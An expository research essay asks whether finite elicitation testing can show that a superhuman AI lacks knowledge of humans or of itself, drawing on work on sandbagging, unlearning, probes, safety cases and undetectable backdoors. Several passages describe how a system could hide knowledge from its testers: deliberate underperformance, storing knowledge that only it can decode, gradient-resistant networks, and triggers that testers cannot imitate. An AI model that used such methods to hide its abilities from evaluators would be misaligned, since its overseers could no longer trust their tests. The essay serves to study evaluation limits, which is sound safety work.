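# Whether finite elicitation can show that a superhuman AI system lacks knowledge

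## What it means to say that an AI system does not know something

Some proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe depend on the system not knowing certain things, especially how people think or that the system itself exists. Kumar and Garrabrant give an example in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). An AI system has to design the mass transit network of a new city. Its developers are not sure that it is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox (a closed test environment) on data from an invented city, and then from odder invented cities. The designs look reasonable, and the system provides metrics and arguments to support them. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the developers should trust the system with the real city depends partly on whether it has a model of the people who judge its designs.

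The developers can see only whether a transit design looks good to the people who assess it, which usually matches whether it is good. A system with no model of its judges has only its knowledge of transit to work with, so if its design looks good, that is most likely because it is good. A system that models its judges can also make a design look good by working out what they approve of. When a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one, the judges' approval is weak evidence of quality.

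Suppose, for illustration, that half of the designs a system produces are good, that every good design looks good to the judges, and that a bad design looks good to them with probability *f*. The share of good-looking designs that are actually good is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*f*), or 1 / (1 + *f*). If bad designs pass only by accident and *f* is 5%, an approved design has a 95% chance of being good. If the system shapes its designs to please the judges and *f* rises to 80%, that chance drops to 56%, even though the judges and their standards are the same.

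In the second case, the developers lose what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement that checks them, which means that the outputs come to depend on how the check works. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark becomes weaker and weaker evidence of what the student knows. Leaving out the human model does not entirely solve the problem, because developers who repeatedly reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again are also selecting for flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts between versions of the system and not within the system's own search for a design.

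The argument works only if the system is ignorant. The sandbox runs cannot show that, because a system with an excellent model of its judges would also produce designs they like. The developers therefore need separate grounds for a *restriction claim*, which is a claim that a system lacks a stated kind of knowledge or ability.

### Systems without knowledge of people or of themselves

A *human-blind system* is one that its designers intend to have no model of human minds, or only a tightly limited one. One reason to want such a system is the independent audit. Another is to reduce the risk of manipulation. A good psychological model of people makes it much easier for a system to deceive its operators, hide activity from them or find a security hole they overlooked, and Kumar and Garrabrant think a system that models humans accurately is only a small design step away from one that manipulates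 them. They also expect ordinary programming errors to do less harm if the faulty system has little information about human preferences. They suggest, among other things, training the system in a computer-generated virtual world instead of on human text and video. They admit that total ignorance is hard to reach, since even an abstract puzzle carries some information about the people who wrote it, and a transit network is designed for human passengers.

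A *self-blind system* is one that its designers intend to have no model of itself as a thing that exists and affects the world. Steven Byrnes sketched one in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), a post he labelled preliminary brainstorming. His oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, would learn to predict data about the world, such as the contents of the internet, without marking any part of it as "me". It might learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico runs an AI project and still never conclude that it *is* that project. Operators who wanted a cure for cancer would have it compute the most probable course of events in which somebody discovers one, and then read off the cure.

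Byrnes expects such a system to be safe because manipulation and self-preservation both require the system to connect what it does with what happens as a result. To learn that connection, it must represent both its own operations and their consequences in the world, and the design removes the representation of its own operations. One commenter on the post agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but did not see how anyone could tell in advance whether a system would turn out to be one. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) argues that an oracle blind to every effect of its own predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default. If training does not reliably produce this ignorance, someone has to check whether a given system has it.

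### Elicitation and the superhuman system

The usual way to check is to try to bring the knowledge out. *Elicitation* is any procedure meant to bring out what a system knows or can do. Its main forms are these:

- Prompting: wording the request so that the model plans ahead or splits the task into parts.
- Tool access: giving the model a command line, a programming environment or the internet.
- Repeated sampling: generating several answers and keeping the best.
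- Scaffolding: running the model inside a program that makes it act and revise in steps.
- Multi-agent set-ups: having copies of the model criticise or debate one another.
- Fine-tuning: training the model further, on worked examples or with rewards for good attempts.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, lists all of these techniques except fine-tuning in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It also cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Every attempt draws on an *elicitation budget*, the limited queries, computing power, staff and time that the testers can use.

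Some writers use "elicitation" in a stronger sense. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defines it as a procedure that puts an upper bound on how well a model might perform. This definition assumes that elicitation succeeds. Whether it can is in dispute, so the looser definition is safer to reason with.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes the capabilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator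 would, but could not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor if a suitable prompt exists but that person does not know it. These definitions leave out abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, which is a serious omission wherever outsiders can obtain the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and train it further.

A *superhuman system* is one that is more capable than its particular testers, given their tools and time, in the areas the test depends on. It need not be more capable than humanity at large. Redwood Research points out that a person can spend a week examining an action that an AI agent produced in five minutes, so people may still be able to test a system that is modestly more capable than they are. Testing becomes a problem when the system can do competent work that people can neither recognise as competent nor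 demonstrate themselves. This can happen even if the system is more capable in only a few areas. A language model that is worse than people at most tasks may still recognise the owner of an anonymous social media account from the writing style, and a hurried safety tester would probably miss this ability.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, formalizes the comparison between an AI system and its evaluator. He describes each party by a partition, a division of all possible inputs into groups whose members that party cannot tell apart. The system is at least as sharp as the evaluator if it separates every pair of inputs that the evaluator separates. Mahran expects the two to be incomparable in the normal case, with each drawing distinctions that the other misses. A single ranking from weak to strong would therefore misdescribe many real pairs of systems and evaluators.

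### Why success and failure do not weigh the same

Suppose testers try a hundred prompts to find out whether a system has a model of human minds. If one prompt draws out a detailed and correct account of how a particular official will react to a proposal, the claim that the system lacks such a model is false, even if the other ninety-nine prompts fail. If all hundred fail, the system may still have a model that a different prompt would reveal.

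A system has a piece of knowledge if at least one procedure can elicit it without supplying it, and lacks that knowledge only if every such procedure would fail. Testers with a finite budget can try only some of these procedures, since the space of possible prompts alone is far too large to search. One success shows that the system has the knowledge, but repeated failures don't show that it lacks it, because an untried procedure might succeed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a system can do, but not upper bounds.

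A correct answer also doesn't show knowledge if it was a lucky guess or if the prompt gave it away. Barnett and Thiergart add that a capability shown in one setting may not carry over to another. Testers can check for luck by repeating the test and for leaks by inspecting the prompt. They have no comparable routine for failures, because they can't tell from a failed attempt which of several causes produced it. The system may lack the knowledge, the prompt may have been poor, the surrounding software may have interfered, or the model may be *sandbagging*, that is, deliberately underperforming on the test.

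Low scores have led testers to underestimate AI systems before. Barnett and Thiergart cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a class of memory errors. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored poorly at first on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced this result partly to test software that discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves from view. When the company kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also completed all six levels of a game in which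 no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores for its own model, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has since measured a similar effect. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that, at the highest effort setting, the newer model scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 98.6% with software that preserves its reasoning. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. ARC Prize does not treat the lower figures as mistakes, because the standard software tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down and keep. That is a fair thing to test, but 17.5% badly understates what the model could work out about these games. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a statement about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation method describes only one testing configuration.

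Which procedures belong in *E* depends on the danger in question. If the worry is misuse, testers need to consider only what other people could get out of the system. With a human-blind or self-blind design, the worry is that the system might use the knowledge on its own account. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those of its developers, could draw on abilities that no tester managed to bring out. *E* then also has to cover situations that arise only after deployment, including ones the testers did not think of.

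Mahran proves a version of the asymmetry for a system that can draw distinctions as fine as its examiner's. Such a system can in principle pass every test the examiner can grade. It can also answer exactly as a weaker system would, so that no behavioural test can tell the two apart. Passing therefore gives a lower bound on the distinctions the system can draw, but not an upper bound. The proof shows that suitable answers exist, but not that a real system could compute them or would give them.

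A failed attempt to elicit knowledge is still some evidence that the system lacks it. The evidence is stronger if the attempt would probably have succeeded had the system known. People who agree on this can still disagree about how much evidence is enough to conclude that the system does not know.

### Two standards of proof

Under the *worst-case standard*, a tester accepts a restriction claim only if it holds for every system consistent with the evidence, however unlikely that system is. The tester therefore cannot accept the claim if even one possible system has the knowledge and would have produced the same test results.

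Under the *pragmatic standard*, a tester accepts the claim that a system does not know something if best-effort elicitation fails to reveal the knowledge and the design keeps a conservative *margin* between the measured level and the level at which the design becomes unsafe. Redwood Research similarly accepts that elicitation may not remove all underperformance, provided that a safety margin covers the imprecision.

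## Writing the claim so that a test could refute it

No test can refute the statement "the system does not know about humans", because it leaves open what counts as knowing and what the testers may try. If a tester gets the transit planner to remark that commuters dislike changing trains, its developers can reply that they meant something deeper. A restriction claim becomes testable when the developers commit themselves in advance to a statement of this form:

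*For every procedure in the class E that costs at most B, the system scores below s.*

For a system *M*, the claim is that score(*M*, *e*) < *s* for every procedure *e* in the class *E* with cost(*e*) ≤ *B*. A single procedure in *E* that reaches *s* within the budget refutes it. The developers of the transit planner could let *E* be every prompt in plain language and every fine-tuning run on data from invented cities, and set *B* at 1,000 hours on one processor. The score could be how often the planner correctly predicts which of two designs the judges will prefer. Random guessing would score 50%, so they might set *s* at 55%.

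### What goes wrong when a part is missing

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came close to testing a claim of this kind. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about those threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (word fragments). Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that had received safeguards only after their main training.

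That result holds for one class of procedures. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Whether this refutes the claim depends on whether *E* includes such prompts. Someone who worries about a model with a search tool would include them, while someone who wants to know what the model learned in training would leave them out. If the claim doesn't name a class, both can say they are right.

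Whoever defines the class must also decide whether testers may combine procedures. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering gave good protection against fine-tuning, and that circuit breaking, a training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped models from using the passage in the prompt. No defence they tried, including the two together, withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt with the passage.

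Unless the claim specifies an elicitation budget, it is almost certainly false of any system that can learn, since enough training will teach the system nearly anything. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that there is always another way to improve a model's performance, and treats the right amount of elicitation as an open question. If the budget is very small, the test is too easy to pass. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps, so a claim that survived a test of 50 steps might have been refuted at 500. The budget's units also matter, because an attack that uses few processor hours may take months of an expert's time.

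It is easy to choose the wrong score *s*, even on a standard test. The biology benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used has four options per question, so random guessing gets 25%. They found that always picking the longest option gets 46%. They had trained their models only far enough to reach 50% on the public version, so a rule about length scores within four percentage points of a model that has read the material. If *s* were 40%, a model that knew no biology could refute the claim by picking the longest option.

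They therefore dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. Chance still limits how low the threshold *s* can be set. On 868 questions, a model that guesses at random will score between about 22% and 28% in 95 runs out of 100, so with a threshold of 26%, lucky guesses would sometimes refute the claim.

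### Four readings of "knows"

Even with all its parts in place, a claim can test the wrong thing, because "knows" has several meanings that call for different procedures.

In the weakest sense, a system knows something if it states it when asked. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) deliberately built models that hide what they know. They fine-tuned one on 500 questions, on topics such as health and lifestyle, with answers that always suited a user of one gender. They also trained it to deny knowing the user's gender, so an auditor who asked directly would have concluded that it did not know.

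A system can also know something in the sense that it acts on it. Cywiński and colleagues tested for this by giving the model questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender, which the question didn't hint at. The original model scored at or near chance. The fine-tuned model scored about as well as the original did when the prompt stated the gender. This kind of test doesn't require the system to admit what it knows, but the testers have to think of a task in which the knowledge would change what the system does.

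A stricter reading counts knowledge that the system neither states nor uses but recovers after a little fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can also teach the system something new. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that accuracy rises in both cases, and proposes measuring, in bits, how much task-relevant information the training stores in the weights. A large gain in accuracy from very little new information would suggest that the system already had the ability.

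Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether *unlearning*, further training meant to remove chosen knowledge, removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. They divided the facts targeted for removal into five groups of 157, chosen so that no fact could be worked out from the others. They then fine-tuned the models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. For facts learned in the original training, accuracy on the fifth group returned to at least 88% of what the model before unlearning reached after the same fine-tuning. Since the fine-tuning data did not contain those answers, most of them must still have been in the weights. As a check, Deeb and Roger repeated the test with invented birthdays that a model had never seen, and its accuracy never rose above 31.2%.

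The method has two limits for blind designs. If facts were hidden in separate places in a model, training on some might not uncover the rest, so a failed recovery doesn't prove removal. The method also needs independent facts, and Deeb and Roger say they could not easily apply it to a capability such as coding. A system's model of human minds is much more like coding than like a list of dates, because what the system learns about one person's reactions helps it predict another's.

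The broadest reading counts as knowledge anything the system can derive by reasoning. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls a fact deeply unlearned only if it does not follow, under a stated set of rules, from the facts the model keeps. For example, a model that has lost the fact that Xavier Ross's wife is Camila Flores can still infer it if it knows that Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) criticizes common unlearning benchmarks for overlooking whether related knowledge can reconstruct the target. A definition with stated rules can still miss derivable knowledge, because the system may reason by a rule that nobody listed.

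Suppose a developer says that a chemistry model does not know how to make any of 200 restricted compounds, after removing every text that describes a production route. The four readings turn this into four claims, here with invented numbers:

| Reading of "knows" | The claim about the chemistry model |
|---|---|
| States it when asked | Over 50 wordings of a direct question about each compound, the model gives a correct route in fewer than 1% of its answers. |
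| Uses it in behaviour | In 1,000 purchasing decisions that never mention the compounds, but where the better of two options depends on a route, the model picks the better option less than 55% of the time. |
| Recovers it after a little fine-tuning | After up to 1,000 steps of training on the routes for 160 compounds, which give away nothing about the other 40, the model gives a correct route for fewer than 5% of those 40. |
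| Can derive it by reasoning | With general textbooks and up to ten million tokens of reasoning per compound, but no text that contains a route, the model proposes a workable route for fewer than 5% of the compounds. |

Removing the texts gives the model a good chance of meeting the first three claims but helps much less with the last, because a model that understands reactions in general may be able to plan a route nobody showed it. A developer who asked only the direct questions could still report that the model does not know, and the report would be accurate if "know" meant answering those questions. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", similarly objects to treating unlearning as "not answering", because a model can stop giving answers and still keep the competence.

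The reading should match whatever would make the design unsafe. If the transit planner shapes its designs to suit its judges, the developers lose their independent audit, even if the planner never states a fact about those judges. Claims about human-blind and self-blind systems therefore need at least the readings that cover use and derivation, which are harder to test than direct answers.

### Whose use of the knowledge the test has to bound

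Redwood Research builds the purpose of the test into its definition of a capability evaluation. The evaluation produces a number that is an upper bound on the score particular models will achieve on some risk metric in a particular deployment. Redwood Research describes four steps, illustrated by a model that might insert backdoors (hidden ways in) into its developer's software:

1. Specify a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors the model inserts over the deployment.
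2. Construct a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or includes easier parts of it. The developer might set programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors while monitors watch.
3. Elicit the capability, for instance by having a *red team*, a group that plays the attacker, prompt the model to carry out promising attacks.
4. Extrapolate from the proxy task to a bound on the original metric.

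*E* and *B* describe the third step, and *s* is a level on the proxy task. Only the fourth step connects *s* to any harm. The transit planner could be bad at predicting which of two designs the judges prefer and still produce designs that please them, just as a person can have good manners without being able to state the rules.

Google DeepMind relied on proxy tasks in its *safety case* for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) explains, DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, the model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of itself and its circumstances. DeepMind uses the proxy task results as evidence that the model lacks at least one of these. The reviewers commend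 DeepMind for making a clear inability claim, which avoids the harder problem of proving that the model's aims are sound. The claim is also close to what a self-blind design needs, though it requires only that the model have too little situational awareness to cause harm.

Like Barnett and Thiergart, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) treats evaluation results as lower bounds, which seems to contradict Redwood Research's definition. The two are compatible if an evaluation has to establish an upper bound but its raw score establishes only a lower bound. The upper bound then needs support besides the score, usually an argument about how good the elicitation was.

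The form of that argument depends on who might use the capability. In Redwood Research's terms, *human-bounding elicitation* puts an upper bound on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, modifying or fine-tuning the model. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* puts an upper bound on what the model might do because inputs in deployment unlock dangerous behaviour. In both cases, the testers replace something they don't trust with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous.

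For a human adversary, the stand-in is a red team, judged by comparing its labour and skill with the adversary's. Redwood Research imagines 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists, each is likely to be more skilled, and both groups can read the same published research. If the contractors can't get the chemistry model to produce a route, the terrorists probably can't either. The comparison also sets *B*, since the testers can aim to use more resources than the adversary could. It holds only while the deployment stays the same. No red team can stand in for everyone who will ever do machine learning research, so Redwood Research suggests repeating the evaluation as methods improve, provided the developer keeps the model on its own secure servers.

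With a blind design, the system itself would use the knowledge, so a red team's skill no longer bounds the risk. If a hundred contractors fail to elicit a theory of the judges from the transit planner, they have shown only that they couldn't elicit one. If the planner has such a theory, it can use it without being prompted.

In a misuse case, the budget *B* represents the adversary's money and time, but in a blind design it would have to represent the computation available to the system in deployment. A test that lets the planner reason for an hour therefore doesn't cover a deployment in which it searches for a month.

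For generalization-bounding elicitation, Redwood Research proposes constructing a model that conservatively represents how the untrusted one might behave. For the transit planner, this would be a version that makes full use of any knowledge of its judges. This stand-in works only if the testers can fine-tune the planner to please the judges as well as it possibly could. Otherwise, the stand-in is weaker than the model they need to bound, and its low score doesn't show what the original could do.

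### Knowledge as what an extractor can obtain

Cryptographers have a definition of knowledge that doesn't require looking inside the machine. Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, consider a *prover* that tries to convince a *verifier* that it knows a secret, such as the solution to a public puzzle. The prover knows the secret if an efficient program, the *knowledge extractor*, can work it out by interacting with the prover. The extractor can request the prover's next message after any conversation, any number of times.

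One example uses two graphs, or networks, that are identical except for the labels on their points. The secret is the relabelling that turns one into the other. The prover scrambles the labels of the first graph and sends the result, *H*. The verifier picks one of the two original graphs at random, and the prover has to show how it matches *H*. A prover without the secret can prepare for only one of the two requests, so it succeeds half the time. If a prover can meet both requests for the same *H*, an extractor can ask for both matches and combine them into the secret.

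The formal definition links the extractor's running time to how convincing the prover is. Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts, and let κ, the *knowledge error*, allow for acceptance without knowledge. Whenever *p* is greater than κ, the extractor must find the secret within an expected number of steps of at most

|*x*|^*c* / (*p* − κ),

where |*x*| is the length of the puzzle and *c* is a constant. For the graphs, κ is 1/2. A prover that always convinces gives a limit of 2|*x*|^*c* steps, and one that convinces 51% of the time gives 100|*x*|^*c*. Repeating the exchange lowers the error: after ten rounds, a prover without the secret has about one chance in a thousand of passing them all.

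On this definition, a machine does not know a secret if no efficient extractor can recover the secret from it. This has the same form as a restriction claim, with *E* as the class of all extractors and *B* as a limit on their running time. The limit applies to the extractor, not the prover. Earlier writers had denied that it makes sense to speak of what a machine with unlimited computing power knows, but Bellare and Goldreich insist that it does.

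However, the definition guarantees only that a prover who succeeds has the knowledge. If a prover refuses to take part or does no better than guessing, *p* is not greater than κ, and the definition doesn't guarantee that any extractor will work, even if the machine has the relabelling stored in its memory. This is enough for cryptographers, who need to be sure that a prover who convinces them has the secret. But someone checking a blind design needs to be sure that a system that hasn't shown the knowledge doesn't have it.

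### Ignorance as zero mutual information

Designs for a "secret-keeping" AI allow only policies, or rules for choosing actions, under which the system's actions carry no mutual information about the secret. Mutual information measures how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the secret is equally likely to be yes or no. Seeing an action that matches the secret 90% of the time supplies about 0.53 of the one bit needed to know it, while seeing an action that matches 50% of the time supplies nothing.

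This condition rules out open use of the secret but allows the system to store it. It also leaves a loophole, because the system could flip a coin in public and write down "same" or "different" according to whether the coin matches the secret. The written word alone reveals nothing about the secret, but anyone who also saw the coin can work out the secret. A safer condition would have to cover the actions together with everything else an observer might see.

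Deeb and Roger apply the idea to the weights, which is stricter. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the true answer, θ the trained weights and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has fully removed the answer if and only if the mutual information *I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) is 0. In other words, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different if the organization had been founded in 1949 instead.

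In the comments on his post *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered how such a condition could apply to knowledge of people. The post is about whether hiding information about people would prevent a system from learning to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly. When a commenter suggested secret-keeping designs, Christiano described them as a game. A model computes some intermediate states, an adversary tries to extract the secret from them, and training changes the model until the adversary fails. The adversary must not know the secret beforehand, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it got the secret from the model.

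Mutual information meets this requirement by treating the secret as a random variable that the adversary doesn't observe. That works for invented birthdays, which researchers can redraw for every training run, but not for what humans are like. As Christiano notes, we can't repeat the whole training process in many worlds where humans are different. We have only one human species and so one value of *Y*, with no variation to compare the weights against. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem for dates by using many independent facts in place of many worlds, but human psychology doesn't divide into independent facts.

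The obvious substitute is to train the adversary to answer questions about people from the model's internal states. Christiano sees a difficulty here too, because the adversary may learn about people itself during training. Its correct answers would then reflect its own knowledge rather than the model's. If the designers give the adversary too little time or computing power to learn, the model may know a great deal about people and easily hide it.

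Researchers study language models with *probes*, small programs trained to read a property from a model's internal states. Hewitt and Liang note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that if those states preserve the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. They suggest also training the probe on a control task in which each word has a random label. Nothing in the model corresponds to those labels, so success on them shows how much the probe can learn on its own. If a probe scored 95% on grammar and 90% on random labels, for example, the grammar score would be weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that probes built as small neural networks with popular settings often had such narrow gaps between the two scores.

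Making the probe simpler may conceal information that is present but hard to extract, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a negative result from a linear probe weak evidence of absence. Such a probe can only take a weighted sum of the model's internal values, so the result covers only what that sum can reveal at the chosen point in the model. Deeb and Roger mention a case where probes failed to reach high accuracy on models treated with one unlearning method, but other researchers could still extract the knowledge with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

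*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines usable information relative to the observer's limits. The usable information in a piece of data is how much it improves the predictions of a named family of predictors, *V*, compared with having no data. If the key is fixed, an encrypted message has full mutual information with its contents, but almost no usable information about them for predictors that lack the key. Under this definition, the claim "the internal states contain no usable information about people" is relative to *V*, much as a restriction claim is relative to *E* and *B*.

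For a blind design, *V* has to include the system itself. If the transit planner stores its knowledge of its judges in a form that only its own later computations can decode, every probe the testers train could find zero usable information while the planner continues to use that knowledge.

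## The argument that no finite amount of testing is enough

The transit planner could pass every test its developers can afford and still have a model of its judges. The worst-case argument turns this possibility into a general conclusion about finite testing:

1. A restriction claim covers every input and every elicitation procedure that could bring out the knowledge.
2. A finite elicitation budget pays for only some of those inputs and procedures.
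3. A system that is more capable than its testers may hold the knowledge in a form they cannot recognise, or may use it only in circumstances they did not create.
4. For any finite set of failed tests, there is therefore a possible system that has the knowledge and would have produced the same results.
5. Under the worst-case standard, one such system is enough to defeat the claim, so no finite budget can certify ignorance.

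AI systems are not the only systems that can't be tested on every input. A 64-bit processor can add about 3.4 × 10^38 different pairs of numbers, and no manufacturer has tried them all. Customers still trust the processor, partly because the untested pairs are much like the tested ones. This may not hold for a superhuman system. If it can recognise a test, or if the testers can't grade its answers, then even a thousand failures by the system may be weak evidence of what it will do outside the test.

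The argument also depends on how the developers wrote the claim. Suppose the transit planner accepts only 20 yes-or-no settings, and the claim covers only its immediate output for each combination. The testers can then run all 1,048,576 combinations, which checks the claim completely if they would recognise the knowledge in an output. They can no longer do this once the class *E* includes free text, long interactions or further training.

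### Who reasons from the worst case, and why

In *My research methodology*, Christiano looks for a way to train AI for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with the system deceiving its developers and resisting correction. He proposes a method, tries to think of a story in which it fails, and discards the method if the story is coherent, even if the events in it are unlikely. He finds this faster than working out how a method will behave in practice. It also lets him work with simple cases and avoid predicting what future AI will look like. He guesses that there is a 25–50% chance of finding a method that passes this test.

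Christiano thinks tests that find nothing still provide some evidence. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he described searching for inputs that would make an AI system propose something catastrophic. He said that if a very long search finds none, such inputs are less likely to turn up in the real world. He does not think such a search is sufficient, because these inputs can exist and still be very hard to find.

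He would make the search easier by letting the testers change the system's internal values directly to see what it would do if a particular neuron fired. But they may not know whether any real input would produce those values. If the transit planner's testers adjusted its internal values until it predicted the judges' decisions, the prediction might have come from their adjustments rather than from anything the system already knew.

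Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more pessimistic. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* describes him as a leading advocate of "security mindset", the habit of assuming that an attacker will find any weakness. Yudkowsky argues that a capable system with hostile aims would search for disastrous actions, so the fact that they are a small part of its possible actions doesn't mean things will probably be fine.

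Shlegeris agrees with him about that case, but thinks that people confuse several reasons for assuming the worst:

- Something is working against you. If ten smart people check the proposals of an AI system with hostile aims, it will probably find a harmful action that they miss.
- Most of the available options are bad, so even a process with no hostile aim will probably pick a bad one.
- You want a general solution. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that works then will also work when nobody is listening.
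- Your work may matter most in bad scenarios. People who think disaster is unlikely can often do more good by preparing for situations that are worse than they expect.
- Many unlikely failures add up. If there were 100 independent ways to fail, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%.
- People tend to plan too optimistically.

A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often much easier to think about than a realistic one.

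Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with distinguishing reasons to believe that things will go badly from reasons to focus on the possibility that they will. Cryptographers can design for an eavesdropper without believing that one exists, and Christiano can likewise discard a training method because of a story about how it could fail, even if he considers the story improbable. But someone deciding whether to accept a restriction claim needs to know what is true of one particular system. They have reason to doubt the claim if the system works against its testers or if its training process usually produces the forbidden knowledge, but not merely because studying worst cases is convenient for research.

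### Searching for a single input

Suppose a system predicts people's reactions accurately when its input contains one particular 64-bit number, and otherwise answers as if it knew nothing about people. There are 2^64 possible numbers, or about 1.8 × 10^19, so a tester who tries a billion every second needs about 585 years to try them all. After a year of uninterrupted testing, the tester has covered 0.17% of them and has most likely seen no sign of the knowledge.

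Sixty-four bits can store only eight ordinary characters of text. With a thousand times as many machines, the testers could finish in about seven months, but every added bit doubles the work. For a sixteen-character trigger, testing at the original rate of a billion queries a second would take about 10^22 years.

Ordinary training would not reliably remove such behaviour. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, points out that current methods are good at improving average performance on inputs like those used in training, but give no good guarantees about the worst case. A response to one input in 10^19 has almost no effect on the average.

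In this example, the testers can only submit inputs and read the answers. If they could also inspect the program, they might find where it stores the number and finish within minutes. Cryptographers have studied whether full access to a system always helps this much.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A *backdoor* is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the program approves it. The bank tests the program on ordinary applications and finds that it works well.

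Their first theorem assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. These are called *one-way functions*. On this assumption, every training procedure has a version that plants a backdoor in the model that no efficient tester can detect by submitting inputs. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Without the backdoor's key, an efficient tester can't find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This remains true if the tester can read the backdoored model's full description, although the description may reveal the backdoor's existence.

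A second theorem covers testers who want to know only whether a backdoor is present. It applies to small networks trained with Random Fourier Features, a method that trains only the last layer and sets the rest at random. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in such a network that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with all the weights and training data. The trainer uses the prescribed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattice problems, are hard to solve.

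They also prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights, does not change. This holds whatever the training is meant to achieve, so fine-tuning such a network would not reveal any knowledge it contained. Testers would probably become suspicious of a model that never responded to training, but their failure to elicit anything would not be evidence that the model lacked knowledge.

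These theorems are about programs that sort inputs into two classes, but one can apply them to knowledge by treating correct answers to yes-or-no questions about people as the hidden behaviour. A model could then appear ignorant to every efficient tester who lacks the key. But if only an outsider has the key, a system in a blind design can't use the hidden knowledge for its own purposes. To do so, it would need a trigger that occurs in deployment and that the testers can't imitate, such as a digitally signed message from the city government.

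The results also have limits. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though most cryptographers believe they do. The theorem about testers who can read everything covers shallow networks with random features, and Goldwasser and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, since practitioners usually go on to train all the layers. They also show that a user can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it, by adding random noise to the input and averaging the model's outputs. This defense fails if the trigger changes the input by more than the noise can hide.

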